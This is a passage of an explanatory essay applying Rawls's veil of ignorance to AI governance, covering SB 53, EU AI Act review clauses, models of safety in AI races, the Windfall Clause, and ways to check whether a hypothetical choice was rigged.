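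Legislators now see the risk estimates. The principle they inherited requires tests when the chance of catastrophe exceeds 12.5%. Real legislatures should not copy that figure, because it ignores later generations. The principle may leave some details open, such as how long a company should wait before using a new model to build the next one. Rawls holds that if several laws fit the principles and the constitution, each is just, and the legislature may enact any of them.

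California's SB 53, a real law about releasing powerful models, covers developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million, according to the National Law Review. Developers must publish a report on each new model by the time they release it. According to a California Assembly analysis of the bill, they must describe whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. A company could therefore describe weak precautions and still release its model, so the law falls well short of Rule C.

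So few companies meet those thresholds that setting them is almost the same as naming the companies. Rawls's legislators could still set them fairly, because they would not know whether they worked for one of the companies. Real legislators know which companies the law covers and which of those companies employ their voters. Rawls meant the sequence as a test of laws, not a description of how legislatures work, so a reader can apply it to SB 53 by asking whether people who didn't know their connection to these companies would accept the same thresholds.

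In the last stage, the authority considers one company's model. Suppose the company puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% and outside evaluators put it at 15%. If the law doesn't specify whose estimate counts, officials who know exactly who will gain from the release will have to choose between them, so legislators should specify this beforehand.

### Whether AI belongs to the basic structure

The more deeply AI shapes society, the earlier it enters the sequence. If it is one technology among others, legislators can regulate it as they regulate cars or medicines. Grace and Bamford's *‘AI Theory of Justice’* works at this legislative level, using Rawls to argue for better laws on machine learning in government.

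*Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel, 2022) argues that AI increasingly shapes the basic structure of society, which Gabriel describes as made up of people and technology working together. For example, software that recommends who gets parole changes how courts distribute freedom. Gabriel borrows another example from the legal scholar Frank Pasquale. A lender who labels a borrower a bad risk charges more for the loan, which makes the borrower more likely to default, whereas an engineer who studies a bridge doesn't change the bridge.

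Gabriel gives two reasons for applying Rawls's principles to such systems. They profoundly affect people's chances in life, and they play a part in what Rawls calls background justice. Even if every bargain looks fair, many bargains together can leave some people so poor that they must accept whatever terms the rich offer, and institutions have to correct for this. AI is now part of that correction when it helps decide who receives welfare, credit or insurance. Gabriel is less sure about search engines and recommendation systems, which influence what people believe but may matter less to background justice. He still thinks their makers must not undermine just institutions.

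If Gabriel is right, the delegates have to consider AI when they write the constitution. Rawls allowed that the list of basic liberties might depend on a society's technology, and Gabriel suggests it should perhaps now include privacy. The parties in the original position don't have to foresee this, because they protect people's ability to form and pursue a plan of life. Delegates who learn about AI surveillance can then work out that protecting that ability now requires a right to privacy. By contrast, Porter and Gibbons argue that knowing about catastrophe could change the principles themselves.

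Gabriel's view also affects Rule B. He denies that a society can satisfy the difference principle simply by letting companies build what they like and redistributing the money later. Payments cannot fully make up for a system that damages people's self-respect, so designers should compare possible systems by what each does for the worst-off.

It is less clear whether the companies that make AI belong to the basic structure. In *Towards just democracies in the age of pervasive digital systems*, Westerstrand (2025) discusses the view that only institutions with legal power to coerce belong, and that these should regulate companies from above. Westerstrand replies that Rawls included the family, which cannot pass laws. American courts have used the program COMPAS to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that it overestimated the risk for black defendants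 more often than for white ones. The company that made COMPAS answered that it had used a different measure of fairness.

Westerstrand concludes that AI providers should share responsibility for social justice. The COMPAS case at least shows that a company settled a question that belonged to the public. But a company that accepted this responsibility would still choose the measure of fairness knowing its own interests. It would be better for a legislature to choose the measure before any court used the program.

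### Starting from Rawls's own principles

Someone who accepts Rawls's principles might skip the original position and apply them directly. Westerstrand (2024), in *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, does this and arrives at three guidelines for organisations that develop or use AI, in order of priority:

1. An AI system must not threaten anyone's basic liberties. It should support freedom of thought, political liberties and the liberty and integrity of the person, and respect the rule of law.
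2. AI should not reduce people's opportunities to seek income and wealth. Organisations may use it in hiring, performance reviews or access to education only if they have dealt with bias and can explain the results.
3. Any inequalities that AI affects must bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged.

This approach avoids repeating the whole argument about the veil and gives the guidelines a justification that many lists of AI principles lack. The order of priority also settles some conflicts. For example, a government could not defend mass surveillance by pointing to benefits for the poor, because liberty comes first. The guidelines cover democracy, which Westerstrand says most such lists neglect, and under them developers should improve people's lives as well as avoid harm.

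Westerstrand acknowledges several limitations of the guidelines. They are abstract and include no measures of success. They assume a liberal democracy, although companies sell AI worldwide. They adopt maximin without defending it against Harsanyi's objections. They also leave conflicts between liberties unresolved. For example, surveillance might prevent assaults but would restrict freedom of thought.

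The second guideline may be too strict. Westerstrand thinks current data make its conditions almost impossible to meet, and denies that the bias of human recruiters justifies a lower standard for machines. But suppose recruiters unfairly reject 30 of every 100 qualified applicants from a disadvantaged group, and a program rejects 20. Banning the program would lead to ten more unfair rejections. Westerstrand answers that AI tends to make bias systematic. That is a good reason to check whether the same people are rejected every time, but not to ignore the comparison.

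Anyone who skips the original position also misses what its parties might learn about AI. None of the guidelines mentions extinction or later generations. The third favours Rule B over Rule A, but the choice between Rules B and C depends on whether one counts a catastrophe as violating the integrity of the person. If so, the first guideline favours Rule C however small the danger, which is as extreme as outright maximin. If not, the third guideline favours Rule B in ordinary life, however great the danger. Parties who returned to the original position could choose a method that takes the probability of catastrophe into account, and Westerstrand notes that Rawls meant people to be able to return.

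### When a rule goes out of date

AI may change so quickly that a rule is outdated within a few years. Rawls's sequence helps if people leave whatever is likely to change to a later stage. The parties can agree to protect everyone from catastrophe, the constitution can name an authority, and the legislature can set a computing threshold that it expects to revise. Rawls had people move back and forth between the constitution and the laws until they found the best constitution.

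This doesn't help when the mistake is in something people meant to keep. By the time they notice it, they also know who gains from it. Suppose a society adopts Rule A while AI's capabilities are modest, without a condition for switching to Rule B, and AI then becomes powerful. Non-users would do much better under Rule B, but developers and users would outvote them to keep Rule A.

The opposite mistake is much easier to correct. If the society adopts Rule B and AI turns out to be modest, developers, users and non-users would all do better under Rule A, so they can agree to switch even though everyone knows their role. Parties who are unsure how AI will develop therefore have a reason to prefer a rule whose failure would hurt everyone over one whose failure would benefit a powerful group.

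### Reviews fixed in advance

A review clause sets a date for reconsidering a rule, so that those who benefit from it can't keep putting the question off. Under *Article 112* of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission must consider every year whether to amend the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses, and must carry out a wider evaluation by 2 August 2028 and every four years after that. A Portuguese government website announced one of the yearly reports in June 2026, in *The European Commission has published an annual report on its review* (2026). The Commission can also amend the thresholds for the most powerful general-purpose models as technology develops, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *EU AI Act AI Office responsibilities infographic* (2024). California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53 every year from 2027, according to the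 National Law Review, but it cannot make them itself.

These clauses let people revise the parts of the law that become outdated fastest without reopening the rest. A yearly review suits a computing threshold. Four years is a long time to wait if AI has already changed who does paid work, so the parties might also require a review after a serious accident or a sharp fall in employment.

Everyone at the review knows their role, so fixing its date does not restore the veil. With a fixed date, lobbyists also know when to act. Westerstrand cites a finding by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, that lobbying by large technology companies increased significantly towards the end of the negotiations over the AI Act. The parties can limit this by fixing the criteria for a review as well as its date. According to a European Commission report, the EU's AI Office should develop an objective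 method for the yearly reviews, with outside participation.

The parties should also decide what happens if a review ends without agreement. If the old rule stays in force, those who benefit from it can keep it by not agreeing to a change. Suppose Rule A instead expires every four years and gives way to Rule B unless developers, users and non-users each vote to renew it. All three groups renew it if AI has modest capabilities, but non-users refuse if AI is powerful. In both cases, society gets the right rule for the worst-off, and no one has to measure how capable AI is.

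Non-users could abuse this veto too. When AI is modest, developers have more to lose than non-users if Rule A expires, so non-users could threaten to refuse until developers paid them. A secret ballot on the rule as written would make such a deal harder to enforce, because developers could not check how anyone voted.

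## Agreeing early, while nobody knows who will gain

By the time a rule is reviewed, people know who gains from it, and they defend or attack it accordingly. They might agree more easily if they chose the rule before anyone could tell who would gain. Rawls's veil imitates that situation by having people disregard facts they know about themselves. But sometimes people don't have to pretend, because they don't know how a rule will affect them.

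### Real uncertainty in place of a veil

The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan used this kind of uncertainty to explain how self-interested people could agree unanimously on a constitution. The more cases a rule covers and the longer it lasts, the less anyone can tell whether it favours them. For example, a dairy farmer will fight a cut in the support price of milk because the loss is obvious, but might accept a rule that ends price supports for everything because its overall effect on the farmer's wealth is much harder to work out.

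Brennan and Buchanan thought that people this uncertain would avoid rules that could ruin them. Hardly anyone, for example, would let a citizen drawn at random decide who goes to prison, even if everyone had the same chance of being drawn. Buchanan's standard example of a rule people could agree on, according to Econlib, is liability for accidents. Drivers know a lot about themselves, but not whether they will cause the next accident or be hurt in it.

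An agreement of this kind actually takes place, so Dworkin's objection that a hypothetical contract binds nobody does not apply to it. But unlike people behind a veil of ignorance, the parties still know some facts about themselves that could bias their choice. Drivers, for example, know whether they are rich, and may favour a liability rule for that reason.

Bryan Caplan, another economist, argues in *Magna Carta Club* that most constitutional rules lock in existing political advantages. The American Senate seems a fair example, because the small states knew they were small when they insisted on equal votes. Econlib's *Rules for Non-Radicals*, a review of Brennan and Buchanan's book, leaves open whether uncertainty is enough to make unanimous agreement realistic.

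### Whether AI makes people uncertain enough

Expecting large changes from AI might put everyone in the position of Buchanan's drivers. Someone who expects AI to change almost everything can't predict their place in society in 20 years from their place today. Pay for skilled mental work could collapse, houses and shares could change in value, and countries that are rich because of their educated workers could lose that advantage. The more change people expect, the more their prospects resemble those of a person picked at random, so they have a self-interested reason to make every position tolerable.

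*Are we in an Original Position regarding the interests of our descendants?* describes a similar argument about outer space by Douglas Ligor and Luke Matthews of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Nobody yet knows which country will have to clear up space debris or which company will first profit from mining asteroids and moons, so Ligor and Matthews want countries to agree on binding rules now. People may be even more uncertain about their distant descendants. The legal scholar Vermeule (2001) notes that over a long enough period, decision-makers who wanted to favour their own descendants would not know whom to favour.

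The three-rule example shows how uncertain people would need to be about their future positions to agree to share the gains. Suppose they know their present positions and think AI will either reshuffle all 100 positions at random or leave everyone in place. The table shows how the chance of a reshuffle affects their choice between Rule A, under which firms keep the gains, and Rule B, under which firms share them.

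| Present position | People who maximise expected utility | People who use Buchak's method with squared weights |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Always prefer Rule A | Prefer Rule B above 76% |
| User | Always prefer Rule A | Prefer Rule B above 62% |
| Non-user | Prefer Rule A above 87% | Always prefer Rule B |

If a reshuffle is nearly certain, everyone within each column agrees on a rule, but the rule differs between the columns. People who maximise expected utility agree on Rule A, which has the higher average but leaves 30 people with 20 points. Uncertainty can therefore produce agreement, but the agreed rule protects the worst-off only if people are also cautious.

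Even cautious developers will share only if they are very uncertain. A developer who sees a 30% chance of keeping their place still prefers Rule A, and the people who run leading firms have reason to put that chance higher. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads Anthropic's share prospectus as showing that its founders will largely control the company indefinitely through a special class of share. He also puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. The company would hardly have made those commitments without expecting to be among the winners.

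But these firms are not certain of success. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve AI. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may want the public to own part of them as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and weak profits. If so, they have some of the uncertainty that Brennan and Buchanan's argument requires.

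But people who don't know which firm will win may still know whether the owners of AI will gain. An investor with shares in every leading firm has little need to guess which one will come first, and a close race doesn't benefit a warehouse worker with no shares.

Governments with a lead are in a similar position to firms. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries competing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If both pause, the leader's chance of eventually winning is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is the size of the lead and σ is the uncertainty about the technology. That chance is 50% with no lead, 73% when the lead equals the uncertainty, and 95% when the lead is three times the uncertainty. A country can therefore become nearly sure whether it will win, either because the lead grows or because it learns more about how the technology will develop.

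### How knowledge of rivals affects safety

Uncertainty about who is ahead can also affect how carefully firms build AI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

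A team gets a utility of 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's AI works. The e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Each team picks the safety level that serves it best, given what the others do. If there are n teams, the winner's safety level is as follows, with a maximum of 1:

- µ/(en) if no team knows any team's capability, including its own
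- x/(en − e + 1) if each team knows only its own capability and the winner's is x
- Δ/e if every team knows every capability and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, and their capabilities happen to be 1.5 and 1.2. If they know nothing about capabilities, both choose full safety, because cutting it would not raise their chance of winning enough to justify the danger. The more capable team then wins without a disaster. If each team knows its own capability, they choose safety levels of 0.75 and 0.6. The more capable team still wins, but with a 25% chance of disaster.

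If both capabilities are public, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.3. At any higher level, its rival could finish first by taking more risk and still have some chance of success. The chance of disaster is now 70%, although neither team has become less able or more reckless by nature.

The next table gives the average risk of disaster over all the capabilities the teams might have, with µ at 2 throughout.

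| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, ignorance about capabilities is always the safest condition, but it helps much less when five teams compete, and less when cutting corners matters more than skill. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a µ of 1, ignorant teams still run a 50% risk. Armstrong and colleagues found that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when µ and enmity are both low. If both are 0.5, for example, two teams run a 67% risk when all capabilities are public and a 78% risk when each team knows only its own.

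Some experimental evidence suggests that a team's place in the race affects how safely it acts. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race in which unsafe development was faster. Once one player acted unsafely, the other became more likely to do the same. Players' general willingness to take risks did not significantly predict their unsafe choices after the researchers accounted for their place in the race and what had already happened in it.

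### What the race model means for a veil

Ignorance of what firms can do helps in this model because it removes a reason for the teams to cut corners. Those teams know that they are developers, want to win and make no agreement. Parties behind a veil are not racing, so they can learn about this danger as a general fact and choose a rule that requires safety however close the race is. The model therefore gives no reason to keep parties choosing AI principles from knowing what firms can do.

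The model also includes nobody outside the race, so we can't use it to work out how developers should share their gains with non-users. And it treats capability and safety as separate quantities, but in practice a test of what a system can do may also show how dangerous it is. If a government let firms hide those results from everybody, it couldn't apply a capability threshold.

A better use of the model would be to let regulators see capabilities that rivals cannot. But Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy makes it harder for teams to trust each other enough to reach an agreement. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing tends to encourage secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks.

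In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that complete ignorance was fairly realistic, because researchers knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. That is much less true now that firms publish test scores for their own models and their rivals'. Firms still know more about their unreleased systems than anyone else. The race model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) accounts for this by letting firms see a rival's progress only after a delay. Real firms probably know their own progress and some of their rivals'.

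### The Windfall Clause

Uncertainty about who will win is more useful for an agreement about money. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that, before any AI firm has a serious prospect of extreme profits, firms promise to give away part of any they earn. The share would rise with a firm's profits as a fraction of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

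| Part of the firm's profits, as a share of gross world product | Share the firm gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| From 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| From 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose a firm earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. It gives 1% of the $2.412 trillion in the second bracket and 20% of the $2.32 trillion in the third. The total is about $488 billion, a little under a tenth of its profits.

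The promise costs far less if the firm makes it early. O'Keefe and colleagues assume that a firm in 2019 has a 1% chance of such profits and would then owe $488 billion every year. After discounting future payments at about 10% a year, they put the expected cost in 2019 at roughly $649 million. If the firm thought its chance was 30%, the same calculation would give $19.5 billion. The cost would be higher still because the payments would also be closer, and so discounted less. A board might accept the smaller cost for the good publicity, but its shareholders would probably object to the larger one.

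An early promise is also easier to defend under American law, because courts judge a company's decision by what its directors could expect at the time. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to the share options Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, shortly after investors valued the company at $100 million. He later made over $5.3 billion from them before tax, but they were reasonable pay when the company granted them.

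Governments could tax the profits instead, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that this might be better overall. They prefer the clause for now because it needs only the consent of individual firms and can send money across borders, which most taxes do not. They also worry that a firm rich enough to owe the money might find a way to avoid paying it.

The clause works like insurance between firms that don't know which of them will win, but everyone still knows whether they are a developer. Non-users may receive the money, but they don't help set the brackets, and firms negotiating among themselves have little reason to set the brackets high.

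### Whether a leader would keep its promise

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the clause to the race model and finds that it could make development safer. A firm that would have to give away much of the prize loses less by finishing second, so it has less reason to cut corners on safety.

The main example has two firms, with µ at 2 and enmity at 0.5. Without a clause, each firm can expect a utility of about 0.58. Suppose both pledge the whole prize, and think that giving it away is 40% as bad as a disaster. Neither then gains anything by coming first, so both choose full safety and get 0.6. Each does slightly better by signing, as long as it doesn't know who is ahead.

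Bova and colleagues' formulas give reason to doubt their conclusion that firms will still want to keep this promise after they learn each other's capabilities. In the same example, the leader has a margin of more than 0.3 about 72% of the time, and would then get more than 0.6 without the clause. About 56% of the time, it is far enough ahead to be completely safe without any clause, so the clause can then only cost it money.

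Firms can still reach an agreement late in a close race, because even the leader can gain from one. If the leader's margin is only 0.25, its chance of success without a clause is 50%. Pledging 62.5% of the prize would make full safety worthwhile and raise the leader's utility from 0.5 to 0.75. But a promise to give away everything needs a court or a government to enforce it in case one firm pulls ahead.

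Some firms have begun to promise to share their gains. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced that the company would put 5% of its shares into a fund. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value grows by half from a fixed starting level. 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出* (2026) reports that the company had contributed the first 846.84 million shares by 20 November.

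The fund resembles the Windfall Clause because the public's share can grow with the company. But the increases are optional, the company owns the fund, and the company made the commitment only after its value had approached $1 trillion. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, report that important questions about control and beneficiaries remained open in October. They quote Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor, who saw in the announcement "an intention to do things in the future rather than an act now". The transfer of shares has partly addressed his concern, but it hasn't settled who will benefit.

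In April, OpenAI proposed a different arrangement, a public fund that would own part of the AI economy and pay its returns directly to people. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* that President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders are both open to partial public ownership of AI firms. It would be harder for a winning firm to take back a stake the public already owned than to break a promise of future gifts.

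### Signs that the window is closing

The chance for an early agreement ends when people learn whether they are likely to gain from AI. Rapid progress in AI does not by itself show that this is happening. If each new model made it harder to guess who would gain, people would have more reason to agree.

The most direct sign of whether the winners are still uncertain is the order of the leading firms. If the lead changes with each generation of models, every leading firm has reason to insure against losing, but a firm that stays ahead for several generations by a growing margin has less reason to share. The same applies to countries, and to occupations if the same kinds of worker keep losing pay while others gain.

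Changes in a firm's negotiating position would also suggest that it had a better idea of where it stood. A firm that accepted a general promise last year might now offer only voluntary gifts, demand much more in return, or ask for an exemption that few other companies could use. A single refusal proves little, since the firm may just dislike the terms, but refusals from the leaders alongside growing support from firms that had fallen behind would be a strong sign.

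People who agree before these signs appear know less about what a rule will do, but they can limit that problem with conditions and fixed review dates. O'Keefe and colleagues' 1% chance was a reasonable guess for a firm in 2019. A firm now worth over a trillion dollars should publish its own estimate before anyone accepts that it still doesn't know whether it will win.

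## Checking whether the result was built into the set-up

Almost every stipulation can favour one rule over another, so someone who already wants a particular rule could work backwards to a veil that leads to it. Rawls admitted to doing something like this when he wrote, in the section of *A Theory of Justice* on the veil, "We want to define the original position so that we get the desired solution." He also conjectured that every traditional theory of justice, including utilitarianism, has some version of the original position in which the parties would choose it. If he is right, finding a veil that leads to a principle is no evidence for it, because other veils lead to rival principles.

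The sentence looks less damning in context. Rawls explains next that if the parties knew particular facts, luck and bargaining power would decide the outcome, so "the desired solution" may just mean a fair agreement. Elsewhere he says he wants a situation whose results are morally acceptable "whatever they turn out to be". But in one case he clearly knew what he wanted the parties to choose. When his veil produced no duty to save for later generations, he wrote that it had failed to secure the desired result, and he changed the parties' motives.

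### Working from both ends

Rawls defended this way of working as part of a method he called reflective equilibrium. It relies on considered judgments, which are moral judgments that people make with confidence when they are not upset, frightened or likely to gain from the answer. His examples are that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust. People are usually much less sure how a society should divide its wealth. The method has four steps:

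1. Describe the parties' choice using conditions that most people accept, and keep those conditions as weak as possible.
2. Work out which principles the parties would choose. If the conditions are too weak to settle anything, add others that are just as reasonable.
3. Compare the principles with considered judgments.
4. If they conflict, change either the set-up or the judgment, and repeat until they agree.

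Suppose the parties behind a reader's veil choose Rule A, under which firms keep the gains from AI, but the reader feels sure that leaving 30 people at 20 points is unjust. The reader might decide that the parties should be more cautious, and change the veil to make them so. Or the reader might realise that they had pictured people at 20 points going hungry, when the score stands for a modest but secure life, and accept Rule A after all.

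Rawls compared the task to describing a language. Native speakers can tell which sentences sound right, and a linguist who adjusts the rules of grammar to fit their judgments isn't cheating. The comparison is imperfect because linguists rarely tell native speakers to talk differently, whereas Rawls allows people to revise a judgment to fit a good principle.

Rawls thought the method was legitimate because no moral principle is so obviously true that everything else can rest on it, so justification has to come from many considerations that support one another. He also distinguished justification from proof. A proof only shows that a conclusion follows from its premises, and it justifies the conclusion to someone only if they accept those premises. He therefore wanted separate grounds for each condition in the original position.

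### Whether the veil then adds anything

If people adjust the veil until its results match their convictions, it may seem to justify nothing. Dworkin's 1973 article *The Original Position* makes this objection with a game of poker. Halfway through a hand, two players discover that the deck is one card short. One suggests abandoning the hand, but the other refuses because he is about to win. The first player can say that the other would have agreed before the game to abandon a hand if the deck was short, but that is only a vivid way of saying that the rule is fair and gives no further reason to think so.

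Dworkin also presents a dilemma about a principle that lets talented people keep most of what their talents earn. If the principle is obviously unfair, we can reject it without imagining any parties. If it isn't, hiding people's talents from the parties leads them to reject a principle that might be fair, so we can't defend this ignorance merely as a way to keep out obviously unfair principles. Dworkin still gives the original position a role, as a halfway point in a deeper theory that must justify its conditions.

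The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy again replies that the veil shows what our convictions commit us to. For example, someone may believe that nobody should write rules to suit their own position, and that people should be moderately cautious when they choose for others. They may not realise that, with the scores in the three-rule example, these beliefs lead to Rule B, under which firms share the gains. This reply works against the charge that the veil is idle, because people often don't know what their beliefs imply, but it doesn't help when someone counts the same conviction twice.

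Suppose a writer who is sure that firms should share their gains hides the odds from the parties because revealing them would lead to Rule A. The writer then cites the parties' choice of Rule B as further support for sharing. The choice adds no support, because the writer's conviction shaped the set-up that produced it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes a safeguard from the philosopher Norman Daniels, who requires the theories behind a principle to draw on judgments other than the ones that already support it. A writer who hid the odds because nobody knows how many non-users there will be would meet this requirement. Parfit complained that Rawls gave no good independent reason for hiding the odds.

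Other critics, including Peter Singer, think reflective equilibrium is close to empty, because its defenders respond to each criticism by adding it to the considerations they weigh. This is a danger when one person makes all the adjustments privately. Writing down the stipulations and testing them makes it easier for others to see which adjustment produced the result.

### Testing an argument for Rule A

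Imagine that a trade association publishes an argument that parties behind a veil would choose Rule A. To test it, a reader can take these steps:

1. List every stipulation, including any the association left unstated.
2. Give a reason for each that does not mention the result.
3. Change the stipulations one at a time and record which rule the parties choose.
4. Change them in pairs and record the result again.

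The tests of tailoring, relevance, acceptance and decision can supply many of the reasons. Rawls's summary of the original position is a useful checklist for the first step. It lists alternatives under twelve headings, some of which are easy to forget in an argument about AI, such as which options the parties may choose from, how many parties must agree and whether people will obey the rule.

The table applies the first three steps to the association's argument. All the results come from the earlier comparisons of the three rules.

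| Stipulation | Independent reason for it | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parties don't know their roles | People who know their roles can favour themselves | They know their roles and vote | Rule A |
| They have an equal chance of being each person | It gives every person the same weight | They have an equal chance of five positions, three of them kinds of non-user | Rule B |
| They maximise expected utility | Harsanyi's theory of rational choice, which others dispute | They are moderately cautious, as Buchak recommends | Rule B |
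| AI is powerful | A forecast | AI is modest | Rule A |
| 30 people in 100 are non-users | A forecast | More than 40 are | Rule B |
| Only the 100 citizens count | None given | 16 non-users abroad count too, and Rule B would help them | Rule B |
| A point is worth the same at every level | The scores are supposed to measure how good a life is | Each point above 40 is worth a tenth as much | Rule B |
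| AI can't cause a catastrophe | None given | The chance of one is 10% | Rule A |
| Only the present generation counts | The agreement is among people now alive | Nine later generations count too | Rule A |

The conclusion of any good argument depends on its premises, so a change in the result does not show that anyone cheated. The reader has to judge whether the reason for the stipulation is strong enough to support the choice of rule. The association's weakest point is counting only citizens, because it gave no reason for doing so and counting 16 people abroad is enough to reverse the result. A stipulation that makes no difference when changed by itself, such as the 10% chance of catastrophe, may still matter in combination with another.

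Changing one stipulation sometimes requires changing another. For example, parties who have no odds at all can't calculate expected utility, so anyone who hides the odds must also give them a different way to choose. Nine stipulations make 36 pairs, and most readers won't check them all. They should start with pairs that include a stipulation that made no difference when changed alone, because they will be tempted to ignore those pairs.

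| Two changes | Result of each alone | Result together |
|---|---|---|
| A 10% chance of catastrophe; later generations count, with never existing scored as 0 | Rule A; Rule A | Rule C |
| A 10% chance of catastrophe; moderately cautious parties | Rule A; Rule B | Rule C |
| Modest AI; moderately cautious parties | Rule A; Rule B | Rule A |
| 16 non-users abroad count; people know their roles and vote | Rule B; Rule A | Rule A |

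Anyone who changed only one stipulation at a time would miss the first pair. The association could truthfully say that a 10% danger doesn't affect its argument and that later generations don't either, but together they make the parties choose Rule C, which requires safety tests. That choice also depends on how the parties treat people who may never exist, since under some of the earlier methods a 10% chance isn't enough to make them switch.

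An argument for Rule B needs the same check. If it relies on maximin and assumes that AI is powerful and safe, neither the number of non-users nor the people abroad make a difference to the result. But the parties switch to Rule A if AI is modest, and to Rule C if a catastrophe is possible and tests would prevent it. Adding the remote village to the list of positions would leave the parties unable to choose a rule by maximin.

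When two set-ups lead to the same principle, the one with weaker stipulations supports it better, because more people can accept them. Rawls warns that there is no weakest set short of no conditions at all, so a reader can't keep strengthening the argument just by removing stipulations, because at some point the parties will be unable to choose.

### Signs of a rigged set-up

A disputed forecast presented as a general fact is usually the easiest sign to find, because it often comes with a number. Giving the parties only the lowest estimate of the number of non-users favours Rule A, and giving them only the highest favours Rule B. Either estimate may come from a respectable expert, so checking the citation won't reveal the problem. The reader should give the parties the whole range and see whether they still reach a decision.

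A missing group is harder to notice. We can look for one by asking who would complain about the chosen rule and checking whether those people appear among the positions. The complaint may also concern something that happened before the choice. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position* discusses the philosopher Charles Mills, who argued that judging an actual society requires a theory that includes its history of racial injustice and calls for compensating the victims. The reply is that the original position identifies principles that people can then use to judge unjust societies as well as just ones. For AI, this reply is good enough only if somebody considers the past at a later stage. Suppose firms trained their models on writers' work without paying for it. A table that lists those writers only as users or non-users leaves out what the firms may owe them.

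Rawls warned against choosing a decision rule without argument. He wrote that ruling out average utility by forbidding the parties to take chances would make the method fruitless, because whether they should take chances is one of the things in dispute. An author who assumes expected utility without argument makes the same mistake in the other direction. Munoz-Dardé's *Equality & Justification* treats the belief that the theory of rational choice settles the matter for Rawls as a common misunderstanding of him.

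A good check is to apply the author's decision rule to a case where it gives an unwelcome answer. Someone who uses maximin to defend sharing should accept Rule A if AI is modest, because Rule A is then better for the worst-off. If they switch to another method in that case, they probably chose maximin for its result.

The list of options can also determine the outcome. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 30% and an author compares only Rules A and B. Rule A wins on expected utility, 40.6 to 38.5, although Rule C would score 45. Rawls accepted that any list of options is somewhat arbitrary, but pointed out that omitting obvious candidates makes it more so.

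### Who can run the test

Much of this procedure is arithmetic, which anyone can check regardless of their interests. People are more likely to be biased when they decide which stipulations to list and which reasons are good enough. Rawls expected that anyone imitating the parties would find it hard to set aside their own inclinations, which is a good reason not to rely on one person's use of the procedure.

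Neuman (2026) explains in *Justice After Identity* why telling people to be impartial isn't enough. A wealthy person who reasons behind a veil still has a lifetime's experience of being wealthy, and a researcher's instructions don't remove their loyalties and unspoken assumptions. People can also share a bias without noticing it. Pettit argued in *A Theory of Justice?* that the choice Rawls attributes to his parties reflects an upbringing common in Western democracies, and that people from other backgrounds might choose differently.

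Philosophical training doesn't seem to solve the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 2015 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman in which the order and wording of moral cases influenced professional philosophers' judgments, and expertise in the subject did not reduce the effect. Anyone running the test should therefore consider the stipulations in more than one order.

It would also help if people with opposing interests ran the test separately and compared their lists. A developer is likely to notice if the argument leaves out the cost of safety tests, and a non-user is more likely to notice if it leaves out people abroad. In their research on social disadvantage, Wolff and de Shalit similarly discussed their theory with disadvantaged people and with people who provided services to them, and revised it in response. In an experiment, researchers can also withhold real facts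 from participants, as in the harvesting game, instead of asking them to forget those facts.

### Asking a language model

A language model has no salary, social class or childhood to forget, so it might seem better suited than a person to choosing principles behind the veil. Rawls sought impartiality by removing people's identities. Neuman suggests that a model could instead approach it by combining the viewpoints of the many different people whose writing it learned from, into what Neuman calls a "view from everywhere".

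The abstract of Neuman's October 2026 draft announces data comparing the judgments of people, base models and more fully trained models under Rawlsian limits on identity. A base model has learned to predict text but has not had the further training that turns it into an assistant. The draft reports no sample, experimental method or results, so it provides no evidence on whether models judge more or less impartially than people.

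The draft does propose a design for such a test. Researchers would put the same question to a model under five conditions:

- with no assigned identity
- with an assigned identity, such as employer or worker
- without knowing which position it will occupy
- with an equal chance of becoming each person
- with odds weighted by population.

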